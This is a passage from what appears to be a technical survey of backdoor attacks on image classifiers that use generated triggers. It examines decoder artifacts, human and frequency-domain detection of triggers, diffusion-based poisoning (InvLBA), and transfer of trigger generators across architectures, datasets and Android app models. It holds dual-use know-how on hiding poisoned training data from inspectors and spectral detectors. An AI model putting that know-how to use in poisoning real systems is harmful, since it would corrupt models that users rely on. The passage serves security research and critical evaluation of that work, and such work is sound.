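The random numbers don't depend on the picture, so they can't restore what pooling discarded. Over many draws they average to zero, and the decoded values in the example average 2.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 0.5, the same as with zero filling. Each draw moves the values away from these averages, which increases the expected squared error on ordinary pictures. If the noise has a variance of σ², it adds 0.25σ² to the expected squared error of the top-right value, because the kernel multiplies the noise there by 0.5.

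The random numbers also don't resemble the values that pooling removed. Those values can't exceed the largest value in the block, and they can't be negative if the encoder uses the common activation function that replaces negative values with zero. Gaussian noise with a mean of zero is negative half the time and has no upper limit. Tao and colleagues also tried learning the mean from the encoder and got similar results, so the method doesn't seem to depend on realistic noise.

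A more likely explanation is that noise makes the decoder less sensitive to unusual features. Tao and colleagues compare the noise to dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. A decoder trained with random values in three of every four positions should cope better with the strange features that the transformation layer produces. Fresh noise could also make the generated pictures more varied, which might help a classifier learn from them.

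These two explanations would be easy to separate by training the decoder with noise, replacing the noise with zeros when generating triggers, and repeating the hardening experiment. If most of the 16-point advantage remained, it would come from a sturdier decoder, and if it disappeared, varied output would be the better explanation. It would also help to know how accurately each of the four decoders rebuilds clean pictures, because a decoder can be good for hardening and still produce speckled images.

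### Checkerboard patterns

Pictures generated by neural networks sometimes have a faint checkerboard pattern. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, traced it mainly to transposed convolution. Each point in the small map adds values to a square in the larger one, and the squares can overlap unevenly.

To see why, suppose that in a single row each input value adds to three output values, with weights a, b and c, and that the next input starts two places further along. Every second output then receives one input weighted by a and the previous input weighted by c, while the outputs in between receive only one input, weighted by b. If all the weights and inputs are 1, the output alternates between 2 and 1. In two dimensions the row and column effects multiply, so some pixels receive four times as much as others.

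The overlap is uneven whenever the kernel size isn't a multiple of the step, or stride. A network can avoid the pattern by learning weights for which a + c = b. With a kernel of size 4 and a stride of 2, every output receives two contributions, but the result is even only if the first and third weights have the same sum as the second and fourth. The network has to satisfy such conditions for many maps at once, which Odena and colleagues found to be hard in practice.

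The zero-filling example also produces a grid, even though its blocks don't overlap. In an evenly coloured sky, where the pooled values are all 5, the same four values, 2.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 0.5, repeat in every block. Their average is 1.375. The rest of the pattern is an alternation of 0.625 between columns, another of 0.375 between rows, and a third of 0.125 that follows the diagonals, like the squares of a chessboard. Adding all three to the average gives the top-left value:

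1.375 + 0.625 + 0.375 + 0.125 = 2.5

A Fourier transform, which splits a picture into repeating waves, shows each alternation as a separate peak. The alternations repeat every two pixels, the shortest period a picture can contain, so their peaks lie at the edge of the frequency spectrum. An even sky has no signal there, so detectors can check that region for peaks.

Each extra upsampling step adds a coarser grid. Odena and colleagues saw patterns with periods of two and four pixels when they used transposed convolution in the last two layers of a generator. The four-pixel pattern disappeared when they used it only in the last layer. They saw no pattern when they replaced transposed convolution in every layer with nearest-neighbour copying followed by an ordinary convolution. The generators with transposed convolution produced the grids even before training, when their weights were random,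 so the grids can't have come only from the training data or the loss.

Odena and colleagues recommend the copying method that came last in the DECK comparison. They were trying to avoid unwanted fine patterns, which copying suppresses because it tends to produce smooth output. DECK, however, has to imitate triggers that may contain fine patterns. A decoder that produces clean photographs can therefore be poor at reconstructing an attacker's trigger.

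Checkerboards tend to be most visible in strong colours. A network can produce an average colour with a constant, but it has to rely more on its transposed convolutions for a colour like bright red. Triggers that change the whole colour tone of a picture may therefore show checkerboards more clearly than triggers that stay close to the original colours.

Replacing the decoder's layers doesn't always solve the problem. Training sends gradients backwards through the classifier or critic, and the backward pass through a convolution is a transposed convolution. Odena and colleagues found strong two-pixel patterns when the critic's first layer used a stride of 2, but only very mild ones when it used an ordinary convolution. The same could happen when an attacker trains a trigger generator against a victim or surrogate model, although Odena and colleagues didn't test this.

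### Letting the original detail bypass the decoder

The simplest way to preserve detail is to route it around the small feature maps. In a U-Net, skip connections copy maps from the encoder to decoder layers of the same size. If a block contained 5, 4, 1 and 0 before pooling, the decoder receives all four values along with its own enlarged version of the 5, so it doesn't have to reconstruct the other three from the 5.

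Chen uses skip connections in the semantic-feature attack because clean and poisoned pictures should have their main edges in the same places. The rebuilt ImageNet pictures have an average PSNR of 33.6 dB, which is within the usual range for lossy compression.

Skip connections would cause a problem for DECK similar to that of remembered positions, because they carry information about the clean picture around the layer meant to change it. DECK's decoder trains only on unaltered features, so if skip connections also gave it detailed maps of the same picture, it could learn to copy those maps and ignore the features that the transformation layer will later modify. Chen's feature loss guards against this. His attack also needs only a small change, whereas DECK must be able to change colours and textures, which skip connections would preserve.

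Li and colleagues' hidden-string attack and *LIRA* go further by having the decoder output only a residual, r(x), which is added to the original picture, x. The finished picture is x + r(x), so if the residual is zero, every pixel is unchanged.

Errors in a residual also matter less than errors in a whole picture. Suppose a trigger makes a picture 10% brighter, so the residual is r(x) = 0.1x. If the decoder blurs this residual, the error is a tenth of what it would be if the decoder blurred the whole picture in the same way. The mean squared error is a hundredth as large, which raises the PSNR by 20 dB.

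The advantage shrinks as the trigger gets stronger. To move an edge by one pixel, the residual has to cancel the old edge and draw the new one, both at full sharpness. A blurred residual would leave a ghost of the old edge. Residuals can also contain checkerboard patterns, which then appear on top of the original picture. The method is therefore more useful for triggers that add something faint than for those that bend or restyle the scene.

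### Changing a picture partway through its generation

Diffusion models start from a noisy version of a picture and remove the noise in many small steps, making up plausible detail where it is missing. Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, removes noise from a latent representation, which is a compressed set of features from an autoencoder, and then decodes the result into pixels.

*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (Xiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents InvLBA, an attack that inserts a trigger during this process. It targets people who use a diffusion model to enlarge a small training set with new variants of their own pictures. Like the striped SIG attack, it alters only pictures of the target class and leaves their labels correct.

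The model first encodes a picture as z₀ and adds random noise n:

z_t = √α_t · z₀ + √(1 − α_t) · n

Here α_t sets how much of the picture remains at step t. At an intermediate step, the attack changes the latent representation to

z′_t = (1 + w) · z_t + b

and limits how far any value can move. The model then removes the remaining noise and decodes the result. By this stage the rough layout of the picture already exists, and Xiang and colleagues say that the remaining steps naturally make the trigger less visible.

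The latent trigger is fixed because w and b are the same for every picture. The pixel changes still differ between pictures, because w multiplies values that depend on the picture and the output of the later steps depends on the whole scene. The triggers are therefore input-specific by the pixel definition, as with DECK, but nothing in the objective makes them exclusive.

To learn w and b, the attacker needs gradients from a surrogate classifier, and Xiang and colleagues consider the full chain of denoising steps unsuitable for this. Instead, they estimate the clean latent representation in one step. With ψ for the network that predicts noise, the estimate is

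z₀|t = (z′_t − √(1 − α_t) · ψ(z′_t, t)) / √α_t

The attacker estimates the clean latent by subtracting the predicted noise and then undoing the scaling by √α_t. The attacker decodes this estimate and adjusts w and b until the surrogate gives the target label. But the poisoned images go through the remaining denoising steps one by one, so the attacker optimises the trigger on an approximation of the process that later produces it.

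The attack succeeded 71.74% of the time on average across six datasets when 20% of the target class's training pictures were poisoned, which is about 2% of the whole set if there are ten equal classes. Its success rate ranged from 98.27% on a reduced version of CIFAR-10 to 39.91% on pictures of 196 types of car. Accuracy on clean pictures hardly changed. The best of the six older attacks that Xiang and colleagues tested averaged 25.31%. Adding pixel triggers to generated pictures mostly made those attacks less effective. COMBAT, for example, fell from 22.70% to 7.86%.

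They attribute the difference to how confidently a clean classifier still recognises the target class after the trigger is added to its pictures. If that confidence is low, the victim model should learn to rely more on the trigger. On ten ImageNet classes, the confidence was 0.45 for pixel triggers on generated pictures and 0.38 for InvLBA. But it was lower still, at 0.33, for pixel triggers on the original photographs, where the best older attack succeeded 40.89% of the time, compared with 72.44% for InvLBA. Something else must therefore contribute to InvLBA's success, possibly the larger training set.

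InvLBA has a control that the autoencoder attacks lacked. Its training set has four generated pictures for every original, and most of the generated ones are clean, correctly labelled and from every class. These clean pictures went through the same diffusion model and decoder as the poisoned ones, so the victim model can't rely on the decoder's mark alone.

Twenty participants who knew what backdoor triggers typically look like could not pick out the one poisoned picture in groups of five. They chose wrongly 80.22% of the time, about the same as the 80% expected from random guessing. The test doesn't measure how faithfully the poisoned picture reproduces the original photograph. That matters little for this attack, because the user has asked for new variants and expects the details to differ.

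The trigger also survives another round of generation. Xiang and colleagues tested DataElixir, a defence that uses diffusion models to remove triggers from training pictures and restore clean features. It lowered the attack's success rate by 16 to 21 percentage points on three datasets, but the rate stayed above 50% on all three.

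## How well are the triggers hidden from people and from image analysis?

A trigger can be well hidden in three senses. The picture's pixels can be close to those of the original, the picture can look plausible to someone who has never seen the original, and its fine detail can have the same statistics as a camera photograph's. DFST's low-sun style changes the colour of nearly every pixel, so the picture is no longer close to the original, but someone who sees only the finished picture may take it for an ordinary evening photograph. Faint random noise leaves the picture close to the original and plausible to a viewer, but the fine detail no longer has the statistics of a photograph.

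Researchers often call a trigger "imperceptible" or "natural" based only on evidence about pixels. Li and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Chen all rely on similarity scores and example pictures rather than human judges. Abbasi and colleagues use "stealth" to mean how little an attack changes a model's accuracy on clean inputs, which is unrelated to how the picture looks.

### Similarity scores

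Wang and colleagues' triggers have an SSIM of only 0.73 to 0.74 on ImageNet, which is hard to reconcile with the word "imperceptible" in their title. A blended trigger, which they call visible in one part of the paper and invisible in another, scores 0.84, although its PSNR is lower (21.7 dB against about 25). Their SSIM is probably low because an autoencoder has to redraw the image's texture and loses some of it everywhere, whereas blending keeps the original texture and lays a pattern over it. On faces, their attack has a higher SSIM than blending (0.82 to 0.83 against 0.79).

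A low SSIM means that these pictures are not especially close to their originals. It doesn't prove that people would notice the changes, because someone who has never seen the original may not notice that the grass has lost a little texture.

Chen reports much better figures for the semantic-feature attack on ImageNet, with a PSNR of 33.6 dB and an SSIM of 0.997. However, the table contains some errors. It lists an SSIM of 0.09972 for the *BadNets* patch on ImageNet, compared with 0.983 and 0.999 on the other two datasets. The ImageNet value probably has an extra zero. If the true value is 0.9972, the patch scores slightly higher than Chen's own attack, which scores 0.9969.

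Some of the PSNR values can't be right either. The average PSNR of a set of images is never lower than the PSNR calculated from their average MSE. The patch has an average MSE of 31.94 on ImageNet, so its PSNR should be at least 33.1 dB, but the table lists 32.1. For WaNet, the image-warping attack, the minimum is 29.3 dB, but the table lists 28.0.

For 12 of the 15 results on older attacks, the PSNR is within 0.1 dB of the value calculated from the MSE. Chen's three scores are 2.4 to 3.8 dB higher than the calculated values. On ImageNet, for example, the reported score is 33.6 dB, but the MSE of 50 gives 31.1 dB. The error may vary more between images in Chen's attack, or the scores may have been averaged differently.

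Comparing scores across papers is risky, even when the scores are calculated correctly. The table shows the PSNR on ImageNet, in decibels, that three papers report for triggers with the same names.

| Trigger | Li and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Chen |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* patch | 25.6 | 24.1 | 32.1 |
| Blended pattern | 45.8 | 21.7 | 19.4 |
| SIG stripes | not tested | 19.6 | 25.2 |
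| The paper's own trigger | 27.2 | 24.5–25.1 | 33.6 |

The blended trigger's score varies by 26 dB, largely because Li and colleagues blended only a small square into one corner, at 10% strength. The stripes' scores differ because Wang and colleagues used stronger stripes, at about 38 grey levels compared with Chen's 20, judging by the mean squared errors. The papers also use different selections of ImageNet pictures, at different sizes (224 pixels across for Li and colleagues, 256 for Wang and colleagues). Chen's pictures are probably closer to their originals than those of Wang and colleagues, since skip connections preserve detail, but we can't tell from the scores how much closer.

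An average over the whole image can also hide large local changes. In Li and colleagues' images, the largest change to any single pixel value averages 83 out of 255 on ImageNet and 91 on faces, compared with 23 for the faint blended square.

### What score counts as invisible?

There is no agreed PSNR cut-off for calling a trigger hidden. *IU* (2026) compares its own faint trigger with an older one, describing the older trigger as visibly intrusive at about 19 dB and its own as minimally visible at 28 dB. At 32 and 34 dB the new trigger was harder to see, but the attack succeeded less often. The 25 dB of Wang and colleagues falls between the 19 and 28 dB examples. However, these descriptions come from the new attack's designers, and a different kind of change with the same PSNR could look better or worse.

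For LPIPS, which compares pictures by their features in a trained network, Abad and colleagues cite a rule that people generally notice differences above 0.5. That seems far too lenient. In Chen's ImageNet results the blended trigger scores only 0.15, yet Chen describes its pictures as easy to tell from clean ones. (The two papers compute LPIPS with different networks, so their scales may not match exactly.)

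A trigger's visibility also depends on the picture it is added to. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025) compares pictures with the same Hello Kitty cartoon blended into them. The cartoon is easy to find on a plain white area and much harder on a complex background. An attacker who poisons training data can choose busy pictures to hide the trigger in. The attacker has less choice when using the trigger on the trained model, because the picture then has to show whatever the attacker wants the model to misclassify.

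The most systematic comparison, *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026), applied ten measures of image change to ten attacks on four datasets. WaNet and BppAttack, which reduces the number of colour levels in a picture, generally changed the pictures least. DFST and Narcissus, an attack that leaves the labels correct, often changed them more. DFST is the only one of the ten attacks that makes its triggers with a trained generator, so we can infer little about the autoencoder attacks from these results.

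Tajalli and colleagues also found that small patches rank better on measures that add up changes over the whole picture than on a measure of the largest single change. Scores from the poisoned training set make Narcissus and two other attacks look better hidden than they are in use, because these attacks use fainter triggers in the training data than they do later against the finished model.

### Tests with human judges

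Similarity scores don't measure whether a picture looks plausible on its own. Nguyen and Tran (2021) tested this with people for *WaNet*, an attack that bends every picture slightly with the same smooth warp. They took 25 random pictures of German traffic signs, made an altered copy of each, and mixed the copies with the originals. Forty people first learned how the attack worked and what to look for, then classified each of the 50 pictures as genuine or not, which gave 2,000 answers per attack.

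| Trigger | Altered pictures judged genuine | Clean pictures judged altered | All wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 8.7% | 6.1% | 7.4% |
| Blended pattern | 1.4% | 10.1% | 5.7% |
| SIG stripes | 2.7% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| ReFool (reflections) | 2.3% | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| WaNet | 38.6% | 17.4% | 28.0% |

WaNet's trigger was much harder to detect than the others, but the judges were still right 72% of the time overall, well above the 50% expected from guessing. Nguyen and Tran compare WaNet's 38.6% with that 50% and conclude that the trigger is hard to detect. The overall figures in the last column are a better basis for the comparison, because a judge who called every picture genuine would score 100% in the first column and 0% in the second. The judges most often caught WaNet when it made a round sign slightly uneven or curved a straight edge.

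A natural-looking trigger can still be easy to detect for people who know what to look for. ReFool's trigger imitates a reflection in a window, which occurs in real photographs, yet judges who knew about it missed only 2.3% of the altered pictures. They also rejected 13.1% of the clean ones, perhaps because some of these contained real reflections. People who weren't looking for reflections might have accepted far more of the altered pictures.

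Nguyen and Tran don't mention showing each original beside its altered copy, but both were in the same set, so a judge could have compared them from memory. This makes the trigger harder to hide than it would be if nobody saw the original.

*Megatron* (2024), an attack on transformer-based image classifiers, showed volunteers pairs of pictures, each an original and its poisoned copy. Volunteers first rated the similarity of each pair from 1 to 5, and more than half the poisoned pictures scored above 4.9. They then saw each pair in random order and tried to pick the poisoned picture. For about half the poisoned pictures, fewer than 48% of the answers were correct, which *Megatron* reasonably treats as equivalent to guessing. But if volunteers reliably recognised some pictures in the other half, an inspector could still discover the attack.

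Xiang and colleagues argue that triggers are harder to identify in pictures made by an image generator, because these pictures always contain some artefacts.

Inspectors who make mistakes could still help screen training data, but they would also reject many clean pictures. If an inspector with the error rates from the WaNet test checked 1,000 pictures, 100 of which carried the WaNet trigger, they would catch about 61 of the poisoned pictures and wrongly reject about 157 clean ones. If only 10 were poisoned, they would catch about six and reject about 172 clean ones.

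An inspector of the training data usually sees the labels as well as the pictures. In the attacks of Li, Wang and Chen, a poisoned picture of a dog might have the label "fish", and hiding the trigger does not hide that mismatch. Xiang and colleagues say this is why attacks that change labels can still be detected. A well-hidden trigger offers more protection once the model is in use, because the pictures sent to it then have no labels.

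### Traces in the frequency spectrum

Software can look for changes that people don't see. In *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) used the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites a picture as a sum of waves. Low frequencies describe broad areas of light and colour, and high frequencies describe changes from one pixel to the next. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar, so most of the energy is at low frequencies, and it falls steeply as frequency increases.

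That steep fall is what makes a faint trigger detectable. With the usual scaling, the DCT preserves the total squared change:

Σ (x′ − x)² over all pixels = Σ (D(x′) − D(x))² over all frequencies

Suppose a trigger of random noise gives the altered picture a mean squared error of 50 relative to the original. The noise adds about 50 to the average squared strength of every frequency. If the lowest frequencies have a squared strength of 100,000, nobody could find the addition there. But at the highest frequencies, where a smooth photograph might have a squared strength of 5, the noise raises it to about 55, eleven times the normal amount.

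Zeng and colleagues examined eight triggers, including a white square, a watermark, a blended cartoon, two kinds of optimised faint noise, and facial features such as smiles that a generative adversarial network had added to photographs. All eight left strong high-frequency traces, but for different reasons. A patch has sharp edges, the optimised noise is itself mostly high-frequency, and the generative network enlarges small feature maps, which leaves traces typical of upsampling.

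Zeng and colleagues suggest that blending adds high frequencies because combining two unrelated pictures makes neighbouring pixels differ more. This can't be the whole explanation if the blend is a weighted average. The DCT of a weighted average is the same weighted average of the two DCTs, so blending one ordinary photograph into another should not raise the high frequencies above their usual level. The cartoon's hard outlines or the clipping of pixel values above the maximum are more likely sources.

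One detector is a network trained on the discrete cosine transforms (DCTs) of clean pictures and of pictures altered with random blocks, noise, shadows and blends. None of the eight triggers was in the training data, although several of the alterations resemble them. The detector caught 98.5% of the triggered pictures on average. An equivalent detector that worked directly on pixels did much worse. On CIFAR-10 it caught 1.4% of the pictures with a white square, compared with 90.5% for the DCT version.

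The detector is less accurate on clean pictures. Zeng and colleagues don't report its false alarm rate, but their test sets were half clean and half triggered, so the share of clean pictures that passed is twice the accuracy minus the detection rate. For the watermark on traffic signs, this is 2 × 93.96% − 100%, or about 88%, so the detector wrongly flagged about 12% of clean pictures.

| Detector trained on | Tested on | Triggered pictures detected | Clean pictures rejected |
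|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 90.5–100% | 2% |
| German traffic signs | German traffic signs | 92.6–100% | 12% |
| CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs | 96.2–99.99% | 63% |
| CIFAR-10, then adjusted with 100 clean signs | German traffic signs | 45.7–100% | 9–17% |

On a new dataset, the detector still caught nearly every trigger, but mainly because it rejected most pictures of any kind. Adjusting it with 100 clean traffic signs and altered copies of them reduced the false alarms to one clean sign in six, which is still too many for a camera system to be of much use on the road. The adjustment also cut the detection rate for the blended trigger from 96.2% to 45.7%.

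None of this directly tests the autoencoder attacks. The closest trigger in the study is the one from the generative network, and the detector caught every picture with it. A decoder that leaves a checkerboard pattern should be about as easy to detect. But the denoising autoencoder of Wang and colleagues may mostly remove fine detail, and a detector that has learned to flag extra high-frequency energy could miss pictures that have too little. Ordinary compression and slightly poor focus also remove fine detail, so missing detail is weaker evidence of tampering.

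WaNet provides separate evidence that a network can pick up traces that people miss. To warp a picture, software has to calculate new pixel values between the old ones, which leaves faint marks. When Nguyen and Tran trained a model in the ordinary way, it learned these marks instead of the warp. They corrected this by adding training pictures with randomly disturbed warps and correct labels. They then showed 50 warped pictures on a screen and photographed them with a phone, which would probably destroy most pixel-level marks. The backdoor still worked on 48 of them.

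### Triggers with smoother spectra

Zeng and colleagues also tried to make a trigger that would be harder to detect with their own method. Triggers made by blurring random patches or photographs to remove their high frequencies succeeded only 75.5% of the time on average, and clean accuracy fell from 85.5% to 76.3%. Optimising a pattern against a trained classifier and filtering it after every step worked better. With 10% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures poisoned, this smooth trigger succeeded 97.25% of the time, and clean accuracy was 84.5%. It is a single fixed pattern, so the result doesn't show that a generator could make a smooth trigger for every picture.

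Further training on the optimised smooth trigger raised the detector's accuracy on that trigger to 82.5%, and it also detected 89.4% of pictures with other blurred triggers that were not in its training data. When it was trained on a blurred pattern instead, it detected only that pattern. With the improved detector filtering inputs, the smooth trigger's success rate fell to 19.7%.

Later attackers designed triggers directly in the frequency domain. *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021) changes the frequencies the model is most sensitive to, and describes an earlier kind of smooth trigger as visible. A smooth change can be easier for people to see because it appears as broad patches of light or colour rather than fine grain. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in the Frequency Domain* (2022) makes small changes to selected frequencies,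 and each change spreads over the whole picture.

*Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm* (2024) warns that carelessly chosen changes to an image's frequencies can stand out in the spectrum, and it limits the size of the changes to hide them from both people and spectral analysis. One limit controls the total squared change in both pixels and frequencies, because the two totals are equal. But the attacker also has to choose which frequencies to change, since the same total could be hidden among the strong low frequencies or stand out among the weak high ones.

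It is unclear how well current detectors would find these newer triggers. The ten image measures that Tajalli and colleagues used in 2026 cover pixels, structure and perceived similarity, but none captures unusual energy at high frequencies. Two attacks with equally good scores in that comparison could therefore differ greatly in how easily a frequency detector finds them.

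## Does a trigger generator work on models and data it was not built for?

Papers on trigger generators often claim that the generators transfer, meaning that they work on models or data they were not built for. The claim covers four situations, depending on what changes between building the generator and using it. In most of them, the victim model still trains on pictures from the generator.

| What changes | Does the victim model train on the generator's pictures? |
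|---|---|
| The victim model's architecture | Yes |
| The dataset | Yes |
| The classifier that someone builds on a poisoned pre-trained encoder | The encoder does, but the classifier on top of it doesn't |
| The triggers that the attacker uses after training | Yes, but only on pictures with a different trigger |

A high success rate after such training shows that the new victim model can learn the trigger, but not that the trigger would affect a model that wasn't trained on it.

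### Another architecture

A new architecture is an easy test for the hidden-string encoder and the denoising autoencoder, because the attacker trains both without a classifier, so neither is tied to a particular model. The hidden-string attack of Li and colleagues worked almost as often on VGG-16 as on ResNet-18. Wang and colleagues claim that their autoencoder transfers to other models for the same task, but they used ResNet-18 for every ImageNet test and VGG-16 for every face test, so they never changed the network while keeping the data the same.

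The test is harder when the generator learns from a surrogate model, because its triggers may then suit only that model. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *FFCBA*, studied this case with an attack that can target any class and leaves all labels correct. Their generator is a class-conditional autoencoder, which takes a picture and a code for a class and returns faint noise to add to the picture. The attacker alters only 0.4% of the training pictures, for example by adding dog noise to pictures of dogs and keeping the label "dog". After training, adding dog noise to a picture of a cat makes the victim model classify it as a dog.

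The autoencoder's training lowers

L = α · ℓ(f_s(u + T), y) + β · ‖φ_s(u + T) − c_y‖₁ + γ · L_visual

Here u is a picture, T is the noise for class y, and f_s is the surrogate. φ_s gives the features in the surrogate's next-to-last layer, and c_y is their average over pictures of class y. The first term favours noise that makes the surrogate classify the picture as y. The second pulls the features towards c_y, so that all the triggers for one class have a similar effect. The third limits the visible change.

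The attack has two versions, which use different pictures for u. The feature-spanning version uses pictures of class y overlaid with amplified fine detail from another picture, so the noise has to make the class recognisable again. The feature-migrating version uses pictures from all the other classes, then adjusts the autoencoder on pictures of class y.

The table gives the feature-spanning version's success rate on five victim architectures. ViT-B/16 is a transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of small squares. The other four are convolutional networks.

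| Images | Surrogate | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 99.75% | 96.96% | 99.88% | 94.38% | 74.14% |
| Animals90 | ResNet-18 | 99.33% | 90.67% | 100% | 85.67% | 95.56% |
| ImageNet100 | ResNet-18 | 99.96% | 99.08% | 99.86% | 98.02% | 99.12% |
| ImageNet100 | DenseNet-121 | 96.92% | 97.86% | 99.48% | 99.50% | 99.45% |
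| ImageNet100 | ViT-B/16 | 74.10% | 70.48% | 99.46% | 62.08% | 99.52% |

When the surrogate and the victim had the same architecture, this version succeeded at least 99.09% of the time on every network and dataset, so the low figures come from the mismatch between architectures. The feature-migrating version succeeded between 99.04% and 100% of the time in all 25 combinations in the table. Neither version lowered clean accuracy by more than 2.65 percentage points.

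Yin and colleagues attribute the difference to the amount of data. With 100 classes of equal size, the other 99 supply 99 times as many pictures as the target class. Noise that moves so many different pictures into one class has to contain strong, general features of that class. A different network that learns the same classes presumably relies on similar features, so it easily learns the noise as a sign of the class. Yin and colleagues say that so few poisoned pictures are enough because clean pictures contain related features, which strengthen the association.

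This account has a gap. The attacker poisons pictures of dogs, but the autoencoder learned the dog noise mainly on pictures of other things. Yin and colleagues argue that noise strong enough to hide the features of a cat will also hide those of a dog, because the features of all classes are about equally strong. To support this, they model a trained network as a vote among the training pictures, in which pictures similar to the input count for more. A picture of class a gets λ times as much support for a as for b, and a picture of class b gets λ times as much for b as for a. If the two pictures are added together, the ratios multiply:

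λ · (1/λ) = 1

The network then favours neither class. But the short version of the proof uses the same λ for both classes, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. If λ were 8 for class a and 2 for class b, the ratio would be 8 · (1/2) = 4, and the network would favour class a. The proof also requires a picture to be about equally similar to every picture in a given class. Yin and colleagues say this holds for datasets of handwritten digits and traffic signs, but they did not test the attack on either. The measured success rates are therefore better evidence for the method than the proof is.

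They also say that the feature-spanning version gets weaker as the architectures become less alike, but only part of the table supports this. On Animals90, noise from a ResNet-18 surrogate worked better on the transformer than on ResNet-50, even though ResNet-50 is much more similar to ResNet-18. On ImageNet100, noise from ResNet-18 succeeded 99.12% of the time on the transformer, but noise from the transformer succeeded only 74.10% of the time on ResNet-18. VGG-19 learned the noise well from every surrogate. Noise from some surrogates seems to be more general, and some victims seem to learn almost any noise.

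An experiment with CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 surrogate and a VGG-19 victim tested each version with loss terms removed. The feature-spanning version's success rate fell to 64.68% without the classification term and to 82.70% without the class-centre term. The feature-migrating version stayed above 95% in both cases.

### Another dataset

Wang and colleagues trained one denoising autoencoder on ImageNet and another on celebrity faces, then used each to poison the other's dataset. They then trained a victim model on each poisoned dataset.

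| Attacker's mark | Poisoned pictures | Success, own autoencoder | Success, exchanged | PSNR, own autoencoder | PSNR, exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | ImageNet | 99.87% | 99.98% | 24.82 dB | 24.16 dB |
| Corners | ImageNet | 99.83% | 99.85% | 25.06 dB | 23.85 dB |
| Edges | ImageNet | 99.83% | 99.89% | 24.50 dB | 24.55 dB |
| Noise | Faces | 99.94% | 99.98% | 26.04 dB | 24.50 dB |
| Corners | Faces | 99.94% | 99.97% | 26.41 dB | 25.30 dB |
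| Edges | Faces | 99.98% | 99.98% | 25.93 dB | 24.66 dB |

The attack success rate never fell, and clean accuracy changed by at most 0.16 points, but image quality got worse. On faces, the PSNR dropped from about 26 to about 25 dB, and the mean squared error rose by 27% to 39%, probably because an autoencoder trained to repair general photographs redraws faces less exactly. Wang and colleagues say that the triggers are still better hidden overall than a patch, a blended pattern or stripes. On ImageNet, however, all three exchanged versions had a higher mean squared error than the patch, though the difference was tiny for edges.

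Lower image quality with no loss of success fits the idea that the victim model learns the autoencoder's reconstruction error, since a poorly matched autoencoder leaves a larger error to learn. But success was already so close to 100% that the swap could hardly have raised it, and the attack might have worked just as well if the victim had learned the remains of the attacker's mark instead.

Li and colleagues ran the same kind of exchange with their hidden-string encoder. The attack on ImageNet succeeded 99.4% of the time with the encoder trained on faces, compared with 99.5% with ImageNet's own encoder. The attack on faces succeeded 99.5% of the time with the ImageNet encoder, compared with 100% with the faces' own encoder. Swapping the encoders lowered clean accuracy by 0.4 points on ImageNet and 0.9 points on faces. An attacker can therefore skip several hours of training. Li and colleagues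 say the pictures in the two datasets must be the same size, but Wang and colleagues' exchange worked with ImageNet pictures 256 pixels wide and faces 112 pixels wide.

The attack also works when the pictures sent to the victim model come from a different dataset than its training data. Li and colleagues added triggers to 1,000 photographs from Microsoft COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. The victim model trained on ImageNet gave the target label to all of them, and the one trained on faces identified 99.9% of them as the target person.

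In all these tests, the attacker used the same generator to poison the training data and to attack the finished model. A harder test would be to poison the data with one autoencoder and attack the model with triggers from the other. If that worked, it would mean that different generators leave similar traces. The *HiDDeN* detector failed on a newly trained copy of the same network, which suggests that the triggers might not be interchangeable.

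### Which earlier attacks transfer, and which are exclusive?

Wang and colleagues present their attack as the first to combine a transferable generator with exclusive triggers, but they describe earlier work inconsistently. In their introduction, they say that Nguyen and Tran's triggers are often not exclusive and that Li and colleagues' generator doesn't transfer. Their comparison table, however, lists those triggers as exclusive and that generator as transferable. Their discussion of related work agrees with the table, so they probably swapped the two citations in the introduction.

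The original results also support the table. Triggers made for other images mostly failed to activate the backdoor in Nguyen and Tran's classifier, and Li and colleagues' encoder works on a second dataset.

The table also lists Li and colleagues' triggers as not exclusive. This is right for faces, but on ImageNet most of the triggers failed on other pictures. Nguyen and Tran's generator is listed as not transferable, but Wang and colleagues give no measurement of this. They infer it because the attacker trains the generator and the classifier jointly.

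### Models from Android apps

Wei, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps*, tested hidden-string triggers on models that other developers had released. They collected 38,387 apps and found 89 models in 66 of them. Forty of the models classified images, and the researchers could establish the exact task and labels of 11, including models for recognising traffic signs, banknotes, pneumonia and retinal disease.

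After retraining on pictures with triggers, the 11 models gave the target label 96.38% of the time on average, ranging from 86.39% to 100%. Their average clean accuracy was 91.15%, compared with 91.22% for the original models. A plain white square succeeded 95.34% of the time and did better than the hidden string on four of the 11 models, so here too the generator's main benefit is concealment.

Clean accuracy fell more, by 2.7 to 8.8 points, when Wei and colleagues attacked four standard networks on ImageNet. The attack succeeded 89.50% to 95.70% of the time. The white-square trigger lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 to 11.5 points, so much of the loss probably comes from the retraining rather than the generator.

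Most of the 89 models were adapted from two versions of MobileNet, a small network designed for phones, so the app results probably cover fewer architectures than the variety of tasks suggests. The researchers measured the success rates on test pictures they had collected. These rates show that models in real apps can learn the backdoor, but not how easily an attacker could get an altered app onto someone else's phone.

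### From a pre-trained encoder to the classifiers built on it

Many developers build an image classifier by downloading an encoder that someone else trained on a large set of unlabelled pictures, then training a small classifier on its features. A backdoor in the encoder can pass to that classifier even if the developer's own data is clean.

*GhostEncoder* describes such an attack with hidden-string triggers. The attacker starts from a clean encoder e and adjusts a copy, e′, to increase

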